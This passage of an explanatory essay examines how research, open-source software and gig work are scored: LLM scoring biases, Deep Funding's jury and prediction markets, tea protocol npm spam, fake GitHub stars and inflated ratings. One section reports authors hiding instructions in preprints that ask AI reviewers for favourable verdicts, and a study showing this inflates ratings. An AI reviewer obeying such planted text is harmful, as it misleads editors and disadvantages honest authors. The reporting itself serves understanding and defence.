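Some of the errors would affect the same people every time. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) compared the words in high- and low-scoring articles from a set of 73,489 in 15 health and life science journals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to research on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to research involving surveys, patients and students. The word "we" appeared in 55.5 percent of the titles and abstracts in the higher-scoring half and 39.1 percent in the lower-scoring half.

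The virus research may really have been better. However, Gemma 3 scored topics differently, giving relatively higher scores to machine learning research, for example. If two models systematically disagree about a topic, at least one of them is biased. A nursing researcher who surveys patients might score lower with one model than with the other for the same work.

Writing style also seems to affect ChatGPT's scores. Kousha and Thelwall measured how hard abstracts were to read, based on word and sentence length. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, difficulty correlated with ChatGPT's scores at 0.33 and with human scores at 0.12. The human scores were Thelwall's own estimates, and he is not a medical expert.

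The comparison across all 34 fields had to use departmental averages for the expert scores. Abstracts that were harder to read got significantly higher scores from ChatGPT in 23 fields and from the experts in nine. The averages exaggerate this contrast because they weaken any link between an article's style and its expert score. But they wouldn't normally turn a positive link into a negative one, and in six fields, including politics and education, departments with harder abstracts had significantly lower expert scores.

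Gemma 3 is free to download, so an author who knew about this correlation could have the model score fifty versions of her abstract and publish the highest-scoring one. It is unknown how much this would raise her score, because Kousha and Thelwall measured only correlations and did not rewrite any abstracts. They suggest telling the model to ignore style, but they didn't test that.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

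Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding instructions in their papers that ask AI reviewers for a favourable verdict. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. They were in white or tiny type that a person would overlook but a program would read. Seventeen is a very small share of the preprints posted each year, though a search for known phrases will miss instructions worded differently.

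In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues tested hidden text in manuscripts and found that it inflated the ratings language models gave them. In their simulation, manipulating 5 percent of the reviews could cause 12 percent of papers to lose their place in the top 30 percent.

The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, found a handful of papers with hidden instructions for language models among those it accepted for 2025. It called the practice scientific misconduct, even though its rules barred reviewers from having language models write their reviews. It did not remove the papers because the conference was about to start. Scoring only titles and abstracts would leave authors fewer places to hide an instruction.

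### What the REF and universities allow

Human experts will score the research in the next round. The guidance from REF 2029 (2025), which became final in November 2026, defines the exercise as "a process of expert review" and gives each of the 34 fields its own expert panel. The results will inform the distribution of about £2 billion a year. Catriona Firth of Research England said the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI when so much money is at stake, according to Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026). Firth added that the funders would not adopt anything radically different in the round after 2029 without testing it.

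Universities do much of the selecting before the panels see anything. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows generative AI to help with modelling and drafting, but not with decisions about research quality or which work to submit. The London School of Economics' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* lists similar early-stage uses, such as finding eligible publications and writing first drafts of impact case studies.

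Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) describes a report funded by Research England, which found that some universities were already using generative AI for assessment. Most use of generative AI for the REF is "happening quietly in the background", according to *Generative AI and the REF*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI. In the survey for the Research England-funded report, 54 to 75 percent of respondents strongly opposed using AI, depending on the part of the process (Research Information, *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*).

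The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* says that participants in the study's focus groups wanted REF guidelines on using AI responsibly and on how universities should disclose that use. Disclosure matters most for articles that a department decides not to submit. If a model's wrong guess led to that decision, no REF panel would read the article and correct the mistake.

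## Deep Funding: dividing money among open-source projects by predicted expert judgment

A panel of experts can compare a few hundred pieces of work, but the software behind Ethereum, a public network for digital money and contracts, includes thousands of open-source projects. Deep Funding tries to cover all of them with a small amount of expert judgment. Jurors compare a sample of projects, AI models and traders predict how the jurors would judge the rest, and the predictions determine who gets the money. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, who described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

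The largest test is part of GG24, the 24th grant round of Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software. It has $350,000 to distribute, half of it from Buterin. The proposal for the round, *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, budgeted another $80,000 for deciding how to divide the money. That includes $30,000 to start trading, much of which might be recovered.

### From a list of dependencies to a payment

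Most programs reuse other programs, called dependencies. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, arrange them in a graph with Ethereum at the top, core projects below it, and each project's dependencies below that. Dividing the money takes three sets of numbers:

- Each core project has a weight, which is its share of the credit for Ethereum. These weights sum to 1.
- Each core project has an originality score, the share of its credit that it keeps. The web browser Brave might score 0.2 because it is built on Google's Chromium, while Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, might score 0.8.
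- Each dependency has a weight within the project that uses it. These also sum to 1 for each project.

If the pool is P, a project with weight w and originality o keeps P × w × o. A dependency with weight c in that project gets P × w × (1 − o) × c, plus whatever it earns from other projects that use it.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives an example using go-ethereum, one of the main programs that run the network. If go-ethereum has a weight of 0.1, it is allocated $35,000 of the $350,000. With an originality score of 80 percent, it keeps $28,000, and the other $7,000 goes to its dependencies. A dependency with a tenth of the total weight among them would get $700. The real amounts would be smaller, because go-ethereum's weight was only 0.031 when the operators wrote the example, though that was the second highest of 98 projects.

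The shares are fair in the sense that they add up to the pool. But Deep Funding defines a project's correct share as whatever the jury would give it. Unlike Data Shapley, it has no value function and never calculates anyone's marginal contribution.

People can predict the jury's weights in two ways. In a contest, they submit a complete list of weights, and the people whose lists are closest to the jury's win prizes. In a prediction market, they trade tokens that pay out according to the weight the jury eventually gives each project. If a project's token costs 3 cents and the jury later gives the project 5 percent, the buyer makes 2 cents. The market prices serve as the weights.

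Under the design by Yeung and colleagues, jurors only need to check some of the originality scores and dependency lists. Traders don't know in advance which ones will be checked, so they have a reason to get all of them right. Jurors can also check a price when it swings sharply or when someone pays for a check.

Deep Funding values whole projects rather than individual people. Under Gitcoin's rules, the round pays each repository, the online folder that holds a project's code. Dividing go-ethereum's $28,000 among its programmers would require another level in the graph, with a weight for each person and jurors who know who did what. The programmers themselves know this best, but they would be judging their colleagues and their own pay. The problem with Anna and Ben would also arise for two programmers whose code only works together.

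### How far the jurors agree

In the trial that preceded GG24, each juror saw two projects, chose the more valuable one and said how many times more valuable it was. These answers usually contradict one another. For example, jurors might rate project A four times as valuable as B, and B four times as valuable as C, but A only twice as valuable as C. The operators choose the weights that best fit all the answers, measuring errors on a logarithmic scale so that a ratio of 4 counts as twice as far from equality as a ratio of 2. In this example, least squares gives A, B and C weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

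The published counts of jurors and votes differ, partly because they cover different periods and the operators held some votes back. The most detailed figures on agreement cover 611 comparisons by 51 jurors between December 2024 and March 2025. When exactly two jurors compared the same two core projects, they picked the same one 63 percent of the time. For lesser dependencies, they agreed 89 percent of the time.

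Those figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, so the true agreement rate for core projects could be anywhere from about 51 to 74 percent. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. If every comparison were equally hard and had a right answer, two jurors who agree 63 percent of the time would each be right about 75 percent of the time.

The 89 percent is less impressive than it looks because many of those comparisons were easy. The lists of dependencies mixed essential libraries with testing and formatting tools. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg calls comparing them absurd. Niemerg later built Verdict, the app that collects the jury's answers for GG24.

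Niemerg's own analysis of the trial covers about 650 comparisons by 45 jurors, who disagreed about which project was better 40 percent of the time. They stated a median ratio of 5, but the weights that best fit all their answers imply a median ratio of 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three.

Some of that gap would appear even if nobody exaggerated. In the example of A, B and C, the median stated ratio is 4 and the median fitted ratio is 2 because contradictory answers partly cancel out. If the true log ratios and the jurors' errors both follow bell curves, 40 percent disagreement would turn a true median of 1.8 into a stated median of about 2.9. Exaggeration would then explain roughly half the gap on a logarithmic scale.

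One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Ethereum programs. Combined with the other answers, this gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. Niemerg doesn't report what Solidity would have received without that answer, so it may account for only part of that share. The juror couldn't see how the answer would affect the funding, and may not have intended the result.

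The formula for combining the jurors' answers also strongly affects how the money is divided. According to David Gasquez's *Deep Funding*, a set of notes by one of the most successful contestants, the pilot's formula gave 30 percent to the repository of EIPs, which are proposals for changing Ethereum. Jurors didn't find that reasonable. The formula used Huber loss, which is meant to limit the influence of extreme answers. A contestant called duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, applied least squares to 374 of the jury's comparisons and got 17 percent for the same repository. The two calculations may not have used exactly the same answers. In a pool the size of GG24's, the difference would be about $46,000.

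Yeung and colleagues say the trial's operators settled the prediction market with Huber loss and scored the contest with squared errors. A model could therefore be closest to the jury by one measure but not the other.

### What the trial showed about prediction

The trial covered 45 repositories. The contest received 30 entries, and the operators used the winning model's predictions to divide money among the repositories. Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* describes a plan to give $170,000 to repositories in the pilot and $80,000 to the people who built the models.

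According to a reviewer in the contest's thread, Gasquez had a group of language models imitate jurors, and this method ranked very high without being trained on any of the jury's answers. This is encouraging because the trial's jurors had used a simple app without AI suggestions, so the models weren't just predicting advice that AI had given the jurors. More elaborate methods often did worse. One neural network was in the provisional top ten but earned no points on the final test because it had fit quirks of the small data set.

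The contest had flaws. One team started five hours before the deadline, fitted a basic statistical model to the published answers, and briefly led the leaderboard. The team knew that the provisional ranking used some of the same answers. It also found that the organisers had not split each juror's answers between training and testing in the promised proportions. With only a few hundred answers in total, such details can change who wins and therefore which projects get money.

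Traders bet more than $10,000 in the prediction market. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three had a small loss. These results are weak evidence of accuracy, because half of the traders in a market can make money even when its prices are poor. The operators call the results good news.

The operators' losses are slightly better evidence. They supplied about $44,000 so that traders always had someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. Someone who offers to trade at the starting prices generally loses money when others move those prices towards the final answer, so the $6,000 loss suggests that trading brought the weights closer to the jury's. However, the operators didn't publish the market's error before and after trading, and the contest had already given traders hundreds of the jury's answers to learn from.

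Even an accurate market reproduces some of the jury's mistakes. Yeung and colleagues describe the jury's expected answer as w + b, where w is a project's true weight and b is the jury's bias. They argue that traders who don't know who the jurors are can't predict b, so they will bet on w. Hiding the jurors' identities could remove the effect of one juror's fondness for a particular project, but it can't remove a bias that most potential jurors share, such as preferring projects they have heard of, because traders can predict that bias without knowing who the jurors are.

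### When the target is popularity

In 2025, Gitcoin ran a separate contest to predict how an earlier round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million. Entrants had 36 hours between the end of applications and the start of donations, and submitted 11 valid models. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, Gasquez won with an error of 0.016, compared with 0.034 for the worst entry and roughly 0.04 for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, so it would have been fairer to compare the models with giving every project an equal share or repeating its share from the last round.

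The winning models relied on the number of people who had contributed to a project, the amount per contributor in past rounds, and how much attention the project attracted online. These measures are good predictors of popularity, which partly determined funding in GG23, since Gitcoin's usual method, quadratic funding, gives more matching money to projects with many donors. The result shows that past popularity predicts future popularity, but it does not show whether the popular projects were more valuable.

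The retrospective suggests using such models to estimate grants for projects that skipped a round, and to flag as suspicious any project that gets much more than predicted. That test would flag a new project that people have just discovered. Measures of popularity are also easy to inflate, as shown by the spam packages aimed at the tea protocol, another scheme for funding open-source software.

Deep Funding's jury seems to care more about what other software is built on than about popularity. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas fitted a model to the jury's dependency weights for three projects and found that signals based on stars (users' bookmarks) and copies of a repository made the predictions worse. Another contestant, Momin, predicted the importance of core projects best with PageRank, which ranks a project higher if other important projects depend on it. Adding stars and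 copies raised the error from 0.54 to 0.58. How much other software depends on a project still doesn't measure the counterfactual difference the project makes, since another program might easily replace a heavily used one.

### AI advice in the jury's answers

For GG24, Niemerg gave jurors much more help. The Verdict app shows an AI-written summary of each project, a suggested winner, a ratio and an explanation. Jurors liked the summaries, and one called them the best part of the app. Few people know all 98 projects, so some help is reasonable.

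But the advice was based on an existing ranking. Niemerg started with weights that Gasquez had calculated and told the language model to depart from them less than 10 percent of the time. The prompt also included each project's rank and examples of how to describe projects at different levels, so a juror who ignored the suggested winner and relied on the summaries would still be reading descriptions written to match the ranking.

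The influence is stronger for dependencies. An AI system searched each project's code, discarded about 79 percent of the 13,099 listed dependencies as unused or indirect, and estimated weights for the rest. Verdict fills in those weights before the project's maintainers see the form. Maintainers typically correct four to seven entries in a list that might contain 70. The weights also set the starting prices in the prediction market.

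One contestant, Anas, reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few of the pre-filled weights, and therefore treated those weights as the best guide to the jury's answers. In another entry in the same thread, a dependency's rank in the AI's list accounted for 60 percent of what the contestant's model relied on, and two other measures based on the AI's weights brought the total to 77 percent. A model can therefore score well by predicting the weights an earlier model generated for the jurors.

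The jurors did change some of the AI's answers, though. Anas compared the AI's weights with the jury's for the three projects whose jury weights are public, and found a total error of 1.037. This measure counts each share the jurors moved twice, once where they removed it and once where they added it, so they moved about 17 percent of the money across the three projects. They also gave 11 percent of one project's dependency credit to a library called immer, although every language model that a contestant named Ash consulted had rated it low.

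The other 83 percent could mean that the AI was right or that maintainers left plausible numbers alone. Several maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. A better test would show different maintainers of the same project different starting weights and measure how closely their answers follow those weights. Starting with a blank form is less practical, because the trial largely failed to collect dependency judgments without such help.

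Originality scores are harder to explain as an echo of AI advice, and language models predicted them badly. A contestant called bobsloki tried three approaches:

| Approach | Average error, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Language models' opinions of the projects | 0.180 |
| Half language models, half leaderboard feedback | 0.097 |
| Leaderboard feedback | 0.031 |

The public jury scores ranged from 0.525 to 0.95. If they were spread evenly over that range, giving every project the average score would produce an error of only about 0.11. The language models' opinions were probably less accurate than this method, which uses no information about individual projects.

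The best approach exploited the leaderboard. A contestant could submit zero for every project, calculate the jury's average score from the resulting error of 0.769, and then use further submissions to find which direction to move the other predictions. This works for any hidden set of answers if contestants can keep submitting guesses and seeing their scores, but they learn nothing about projects outside that set. In the dependency contest, Ash worked out that the public score depended on just three projects, whose answers the organisers published about a week before the deadline. A separate test on hidden answers is supposed to determine which models generalise.

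### Whether manipulators would lose money

The operators argue that cheating makes the market stronger, because a project that inflates its own price gives other traders a chance to profit. Suppose the developers in the operators' example buy their project's originality tokens until the price rises from 80 cents to $1. The project would then keep all $35,000 instead of $28,000, a manipulation gain of 1.25 before trading losses. If the jury later confirms a score of 0.8, each token pays 80 cents, and anyone who bet against the developers makes money.

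But the developers lose at most 20 cents per token, so they would have to buy more than 35,000 tokens before their losses exceeded the extra $7,000, and somebody would have to sell them that many. When the operators described this safeguard, trading in the GG24 markets totaled about $1,500. The operators would also supply some tokens themselves, but their $30,000 budget for this had to cover every project. With so little trading, the developers could cheat and lose little money.

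Gasquez warns that a trader who arrives early can earn more than one with a better model, which may discourage good model builders, and that a project could push up its price at the last minute, when other traders have little time to respond. The operators also admit that the amount of money they put in affects the weights. Prices hardly move if they put in too much and swing wildly if they put in too little.

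Gitcoin's rules provide the stronger protection by letting a human judgment replace the market's weight when someone appears to have manipulated it. This could stop the developers in the example from gaining anything, but only if someone notices the manipulation. It also depends on the people who make that decision, whose role the market was supposed to reduce.

Those people have a lot of discretion. A committee reads the jurors' comparisons and accepts only those with strong explanations. Its first three members were Devansh Mehta, one of the round's operators, and Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson of the Dev Tools Guild, which had repositories in the trial. The operators carried 44 of the trial's repositories into GG24 without further checks. The trial's winning model then chose 80 of 201 other candidates, and the operators removed some of those by hand and added Deep Funding's own repository.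 A project's payment therefore depends on these decisions as well as on the jury's opinion and the market's predictions. The operators disclosed all of this, and none of it shows that anyone acted unfairly.

Counting repositories instead of projects can also make funding depend on how a project divides its code. Grow the Pie, an analytics service, had divided its code into three repositories, none of which qualified on its own. If a project's repositories do qualify, splitting can increase its total funding when jurors are reluctant to give any repository a very low value. The operators kept the question about how many times more valuable one project is than another partly to limit this advantage, although that question also allowed the answer of 999.

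### The unfinished GG24 round

In their status update, the operators reported about 500 evaluations from 50 people. Around 200 were comparisons of core projects, so each of the 98 projects appeared in about four on average. Another 50 were judgments of originality, about one for every two projects, and 240 were judgments of dependencies. The division of money therefore had to depend mostly on predictions, especially for the thousands of smaller dependencies.

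Niemerg found that only about 20 jurors completed the process, despite a public endorsement from Buterin. The best answers came when Mehta met maintainers in person or called them. Niemerg recommends requiring someone from each project to complete the evaluation before the project can receive money. That would bring in people who know the software, but they would also be judging projects that compete with theirs for the same funding.

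The operators later expanded the jury. One contestant, Duemelin, estimated that the change between May and June 2026 added about 0.01 to the errors of originality predictions that had been within 0.02 to 0.03 of the jury's answers. Adding jurors can noticeably change the answers that contestants are trying to predict, even if the software hasn't changed.

Gasquez asks why the operators don't skip the market and pay projects directly based on the comparisons. That would be possible for the 98 core projects, though the weights would be noisy, but thousands of dependencies require some kind of prediction. Gasquez also points out that nobody has defined a test of whether the final weights are good. One possible test is to collect some comparisons from jurors who see no AI advice, keep them hidden, and check whether the market predicts them better than the starting weights do.

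The operators planned to publish the evaluations, settle the trades and set the payments after Gitcoin's next round, GG25. They do not appear to have published a final allocation for GG24. Once they do, they will have to get the money to about 3,000 repositories, and they don't know how many will claim it.

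## The tea protocol: paying open-source authors by software usage

Deep Funding relies on jurors to judge how much each project matters. The tea protocol instead scores open-source software using public records of which programs depend on which, and pays the authors in a cryptocurrency called TEA. In the project's white paper, *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers*, Howell, Borrel and colleagues argue that donations go to well-known programs, while the people who maintain the software those programs depend on usually get nothing.

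Programmers publish reusable pieces of code, called packages, in public registries. The largest registry that tea covers is npm, which holds more than three million packages, mostly for JavaScript. Each package lists the other packages it depends on, so anyone can map the whole network of dependencies. Publishing is free, and nobody has to approve a package first.

### How a ring of empty packages raises its own score

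Tea's score, teaRank, builds on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) explain PageRank as a random walk across web pages. In the version for packages, the walker usually moves from a package to one of its dependencies but sometimes jumps to a random package. A package's score is the share of time the walker spends on it, so a package scores higher when high-scoring packages depend on it.

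Suppose there are four packages: an app, a library it depends on, and two empty packages, X and Y. The walker follows a dependency 80 percent of the time and otherwise jumps. It always jumps from a package that has no dependencies.

| Package | X and Y unconnected | X and Y depend on each other | Same ring, but jumps lead only to the app and the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 20.8% | 7.8% | 35.7% |
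| Library | 37.5% | 14.1% | 64.3% |
| X | 20.8% | 39.1% | 0% |
| Y | 20.8% | 39.1% | 0% |

Once X and Y list each other as dependencies, a walker that lands on either moves back and forth between them for five steps on average before jumping away. The scores of X and Y nearly double, and the library loses more than 60 percent of its score even though the app still uses it.

Tea has not published its exact formula. *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) reports that teaRank uses a logarithmic scale and depends largely on how many packages rely on a package, directly or indirectly. It also reports that teaRank limits the share of a package's influence that can pass to its dependencies. In the four-package example, lowering that share from 80 to 50 percent would still leave X and Y with 31 percent each and the library with 23 percent. X and Y stay ahead of the library at any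 share above zero.

Another defence monitors how fast a registered package's tree of dependent packages grows. Wyss and colleagues point out that a spammer could publish packages slowly enough to imitate natural growth.

### The spam waves of 2024

An author registers a package by adding a small file, tea.yaml, that identifies the account to pay. Under tea's design, registered packages above a minimum score receive tokens in proportion to teaRank. In early 2024, tea opened a trial network. Its tokens were worthless, but users also earned points that they hoped to exchange for real tokens later.

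npm normally received 500 to 1,000 new packages a day. Phylum's *Digital Detritus*, a security company's report from April 2024, describes a rise to more than seven times the usual number. Phylum found a script, apparently behind one of the campaigns, that cycled through a set of npm accounts and published packages under random names. One of these packages, far-web3-neck, had 7,721 dependents, meaning packages that listed it as a dependency. The person apparently responsible had complained in tea's chat about being unable to claim a reward. Another package, random-job-selector, had more than 99,000 dependents, according to heise online's *Open Source*, and itself depended on random-drink-selector and random-religion-selector.

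Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens* traced another flood, of about 15,000 packages, to one developer with several accounts. Gooding (2024) reported in *Massive Automated Spam Campaign Abuses GitHub to Flood npm Registry* that npm received more than 48,000 packages on 8 April 2024, and that another wave in July brought thousands more within a week.

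Estimates of the number of tea spam packages on npm differ by a factor of about three. Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024) estimated from a hand-checked random sample of 900 new packages that npm had received 613,000 to 667,000 of them in about six months. Wyss and colleagues examined the whole registry as of March 2025 and counted 207,101. Some of the gap may arise because Wyss and colleagues counted only packages they could link to one registered with tea through dependencies or shared authors, while Phylum also looked for signs such as gibberish names.

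Wyss and colleagues classified 98.6 percent of the 50,953 registered packages as likely spam. Their filter flagged every package created since the start of 2024 with at most 350 downloads a week, which automated programs alone can produce. An honest beginner's package would often meet those criteria too. But only 2.7 percent of the flagged packages had a file structure that no other flagged package shared, compared with 73.6 percent of those that looked legitimate, so most of the flagged packages were probably copies.

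### Amazon's count and the cost to others

In November 2025, *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, called the spam one of the largest package floods in the history of open-source registries. AWS researchers had introduced a new detection rule on 24 October and finished reporting packages on 12 November. They found packages that depended on one another in circles, like X and Y, and scripts that generated and published more packages.

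Those dates show when Amazon found the packages, not when spammers published them. When Wyss and colleagues checked, about 194,000 of the packages they had flagged were still on npm, so the two counts may overlap heavily. One package on Amazon's list, amazing_wallaby_z3n, recorded in OSV's *MAL-2025-83130* (2025), has a name similar to beneficial_cougar_z3n, which Wyss and colleagues had found months earlier. In *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, Burckhardt (2025) objected to news reports of a new "worm" because the security company Socket had tracked the same kind of spam for nearly two years.

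AWS wrote that the spammers were extracting financial benefits, but the public could not buy TEA on exchanges until June 2026. Until then, the spammers were hoping for a future payout. None of these reports shows how much they eventually received.

The payment scheme immediately burdened organisations that did not run it. npm had to store the spam packages, and in 2024 it removed them more slowly than spammers added new ones. RubyGems, the registry for another programming language, had to spend time tightening its publishing limits, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *tea.xyz causes open source software spam problems again*. Security researchers had to search through more junk to find real malware.

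### Tea's response and launch

The white paper relies on paid reviewers called tea tasters, who deposit tokens and can lose them for bad reviews. Phylum objected that a spammer could use a second account to become a taster and approve their own spam. The white paper rejects identity certificates from a central authority as contrary to the project's principles.

In a May 2026 filing, the Tea Association, the Swiss non-profit that runs the network, says it later verified identities and ran a further analysis to remove fake participants from the trial's payment list. The filing doesn't give the number of people removed or how many of them were honest.

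MEXC's *Tea’s TGE* (2026) reports that the token launched on 4 June 2026 and questions whether anyone will need to buy it. The association set aside 15 percent of the 100 billion tokens for maintainers of open-source packages. It plans to divide them according to teaRank, other evidence of contribution, and cryptographic keys that developers use to sign their code. Another 5 percent is for participants in the trial. Token holders do not yet govern the network, so the association still makes most decisions.

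### Fake stars on GitHub

A simpler measure of a project's importance is how many users have given it a star, or bookmark, on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code. Some investors look at star counts, and merchants sell stars, often in batches of at least 50.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, does almost nothing else and never returns. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers of fake stars can make accounts look realistic, but they still have to deliver the stars on time.

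The search flagged 6.0 million stars, just under 2 percent of the total. Some were on popular projects that probably hadn't bought them, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only projects where suspected fake stars made up more than half of the new stars in some month, numbered more than 50 that month, and exceeded 10 percent of the project's total. This left 18,617 projects. In July 2024, they made up about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars.

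The method found 81 percent of the projects in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90 percent of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. This difference is good evidence that the projects were suspicious, but weaker evidence that they bought stars, since GitHub may have removed many of them for spreading malware. Nobody outside GitHub can easily check whether a particular star is genuine.

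Buying stars seems to attract little real attention. A 1 percent increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07 percent more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with a 1 percent rise in real stars. After two months, it was associated with slightly fewer real stars. Struggling projects may be more likely to buy stars, so the purchase may not cause the later decline. But if a payment scheme counted stars directly, a buyer could profit without attracting any real users.

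### Commits and lines of code

Paying programmers for each commit (a saved change to the code) would reward them for splitting one change into ten. Howell and colleagues note that developers supply the lines of code and commit messages themselves and can fake them. Some already fake activity for other reasons. A study by He and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the accounts in star campaigns also uploaded code, and some of these seemed to create artificial projects to avoid detection.

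These counts would mislead even if nobody cheated. A programmer who replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job has usually improved the program, but in a line count this would register as a small contribution or even a loss. Left-pad, a package of 11 lines, broke many other projects when its author removed it from npm in 2016. It would have scored close to zero on a line count but high on a count of its dependents, even though a competent programmer could have rewritten it in minutes.

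AI makes the counts even less informative, because a model can write thousands of lines while a person writes ten. Much of the person's contribution is then deciding what the program should do and checking that it works, which may add no lines. In a press release published by The Block, tea predicts that a surge in AI-written contributions will force projects to score contributors. Tea has an interest in that prediction because it offers such a score, but AI could also make spam packages harder to spot by filling them with plausible code.

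### Which defences would have worked

*Identity checks* on the people who get paid would have stopped one person from collecting under many names, a problem Data Shapley also has. They would not have stopped fake dependents, because a package can raise another's score without being registered with tea. Tea would have had to check the publishers of those packages too, or ignore the ones it couldn't check. One group of four accounts published 7,224 of the likely spam packages, so tea would also have needed to limit how much one person's packages could add to a score. The checks would also cost honest newcomers their anonymity and exclude those without accepted documents from payment. Signing keys are less intrusive, but anyone can create several, and requiring a long history of signed work would exclude newcomers.

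*Delays* work only if the fakes disappear in the meantime. A month's wait would have excluded most of the projects with fake stars, because 84 percent of them were active for less than ten days. It would have excluded much less tea spam, since nearly 94 percent of the flagged packages were still on npm when Wyss and colleagues checked, about a year after the first wave. A delay might also force honest authors to give up if they can't afford to work unpaid.

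*Human review* would probably have caught most of this spam, because empty packages with random names are easy to recognise. Checking all 50,953 registered packages at ten minutes each would take about 8,500 hours, but tea could have limited review to packages about to receive a substantial payment. The reviewers would need to be independent of the authors. Newcomers would have to wait for review, and a hurried reviewer might mistake a small but useful package for an empty one.

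*Paying only established packages* would have been the most effective defence against these particular campaigns. If tea had required either a creation date before 2024 or more than 350 weekly downloads, only 702 of the registered packages would have qualified. Spammers could then have faked downloads, so a low threshold would not have worked for long.

In a stronger version, shown in the last column of the four-package table, random jumps lead only to packages that people already trust. A ring then gets nothing unless a trusted package depends on one of its members. But an honest newcomer also gets nothing until a trusted project uses their package. Howell and colleagues had warned that paying only by the number of dependents would protect incumbents such as lodash, which had 176,308 dependents, from better alternatives.

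## Star ratings on gig platforms: what they measure and whom they penalise

The tea protocol scored software without asking its users. Gig platforms, apps that match customers with independent workers for single jobs, ask the customer to rate the worker after each job. A rating is more direct evidence than a count of dependencies because the customer has seen the work. But customers mostly judge whether the job went well for them, and they rarely know how well another worker would have done it.

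### From ratings to a score

Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings from riders. It leaves out ratings from riders it considers overly negative or biased, and low ratings that riders gave for reasons such as traffic or price. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), drivers whose average falls below the minimum for their city can lose access to part or all of the platform, though Colorado drivers may appeal. The minimum in Minneapolis–St Paul was 4.5 when Uber (2023) presented its rules there.

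Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work such as programming and design, uses a different formula, given in Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated*:

Job Success Score = (successful outcomes − negative outcomes) / total outcomes

With ten contracts of equal weight, one negative outcome lowers the score from 100 to 80 percent, because Upwork subtracts the one failure from the nine successes before dividing by ten. But Upwork says it gives more weight to contracts with higher earnings and counts every 90 days with a payment as an extra job, up to a weight of eight. If one of the nine successful contracts had that maximum weight, the same failure would leave the freelancer with (16 − 1) / 17, or 88 percent.

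Upwork calculates the score over the past 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three. A score of 90 percent or more puts a freelancer on track for "Top Rated" status, while freelancers below 79 percent may struggle to win new work, according to Upwork. Clients see the score and the status in search results, so a freelancer with a low score may get fewer chances to improve it.

### One angry customer in ten

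A new worker's average rating depends heavily on luck. The table shows how the average of a driver with ten ratings changes if one rider gives one star instead of five.

| The ten ratings | Average | Average after one five becomes a one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fives | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Nine fives, one four | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Eight fives, two fours | 4.8 | 4.4 |

If Uber applied a minimum of 4.5 to a driver with only ten ratings, the last driver would fall below it. Two more five-star rides would bring the average back to 4.5, but only if the driver could still work. For a driver with 500 ratings, the same angry rider would lower the average by 0.008, and it would take 38 such riders to bring a 4.8 average below 4.5.

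About 0.9 percent of ratings on an online labour market discussed below were one star. If clients gave one-star ratings at random, about one worker in twelve would get at least one in their first ten ratings.

### Why ratings rise faster than satisfaction

On many platforms nearly everyone gets five stars, so a minimum rating of 4.5 is less strict than it sounds. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large, unnamed online labour market. Clients' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces.

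The workers may have improved, or the clients may have lowered their standards. To tell these explanations apart, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with other signs of satisfaction. For a while, the platform also asked clients for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or future clients. Between June 2014 and February 2015, the private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Of the clients who said privately that they would "definitely not" hire the worker again, 28 percent still gave about four stars or more in public. Clients almost never praised a worker in private while rating them badly in public.

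The researchers also trained a program on 1,492 early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text. Over ten years, actual ratings rose by 0.90 stars, but the ratings predicted from the text rose by only 0.29. By this estimate, lower standards would account for 68 percent of the increase. The estimate was 57 percent when the program was trained on a larger sample from later years. Identical sentences also came with more stars in 2015 than in 2008. For example, work that clients called "terrible" got 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to a 2020 version of the paper by Filippas and colleagues.

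They consider the text-based estimates conservative, because written praise may have become inflated too. I would be less sure of that if the text were the only evidence, since short reviews are vague.

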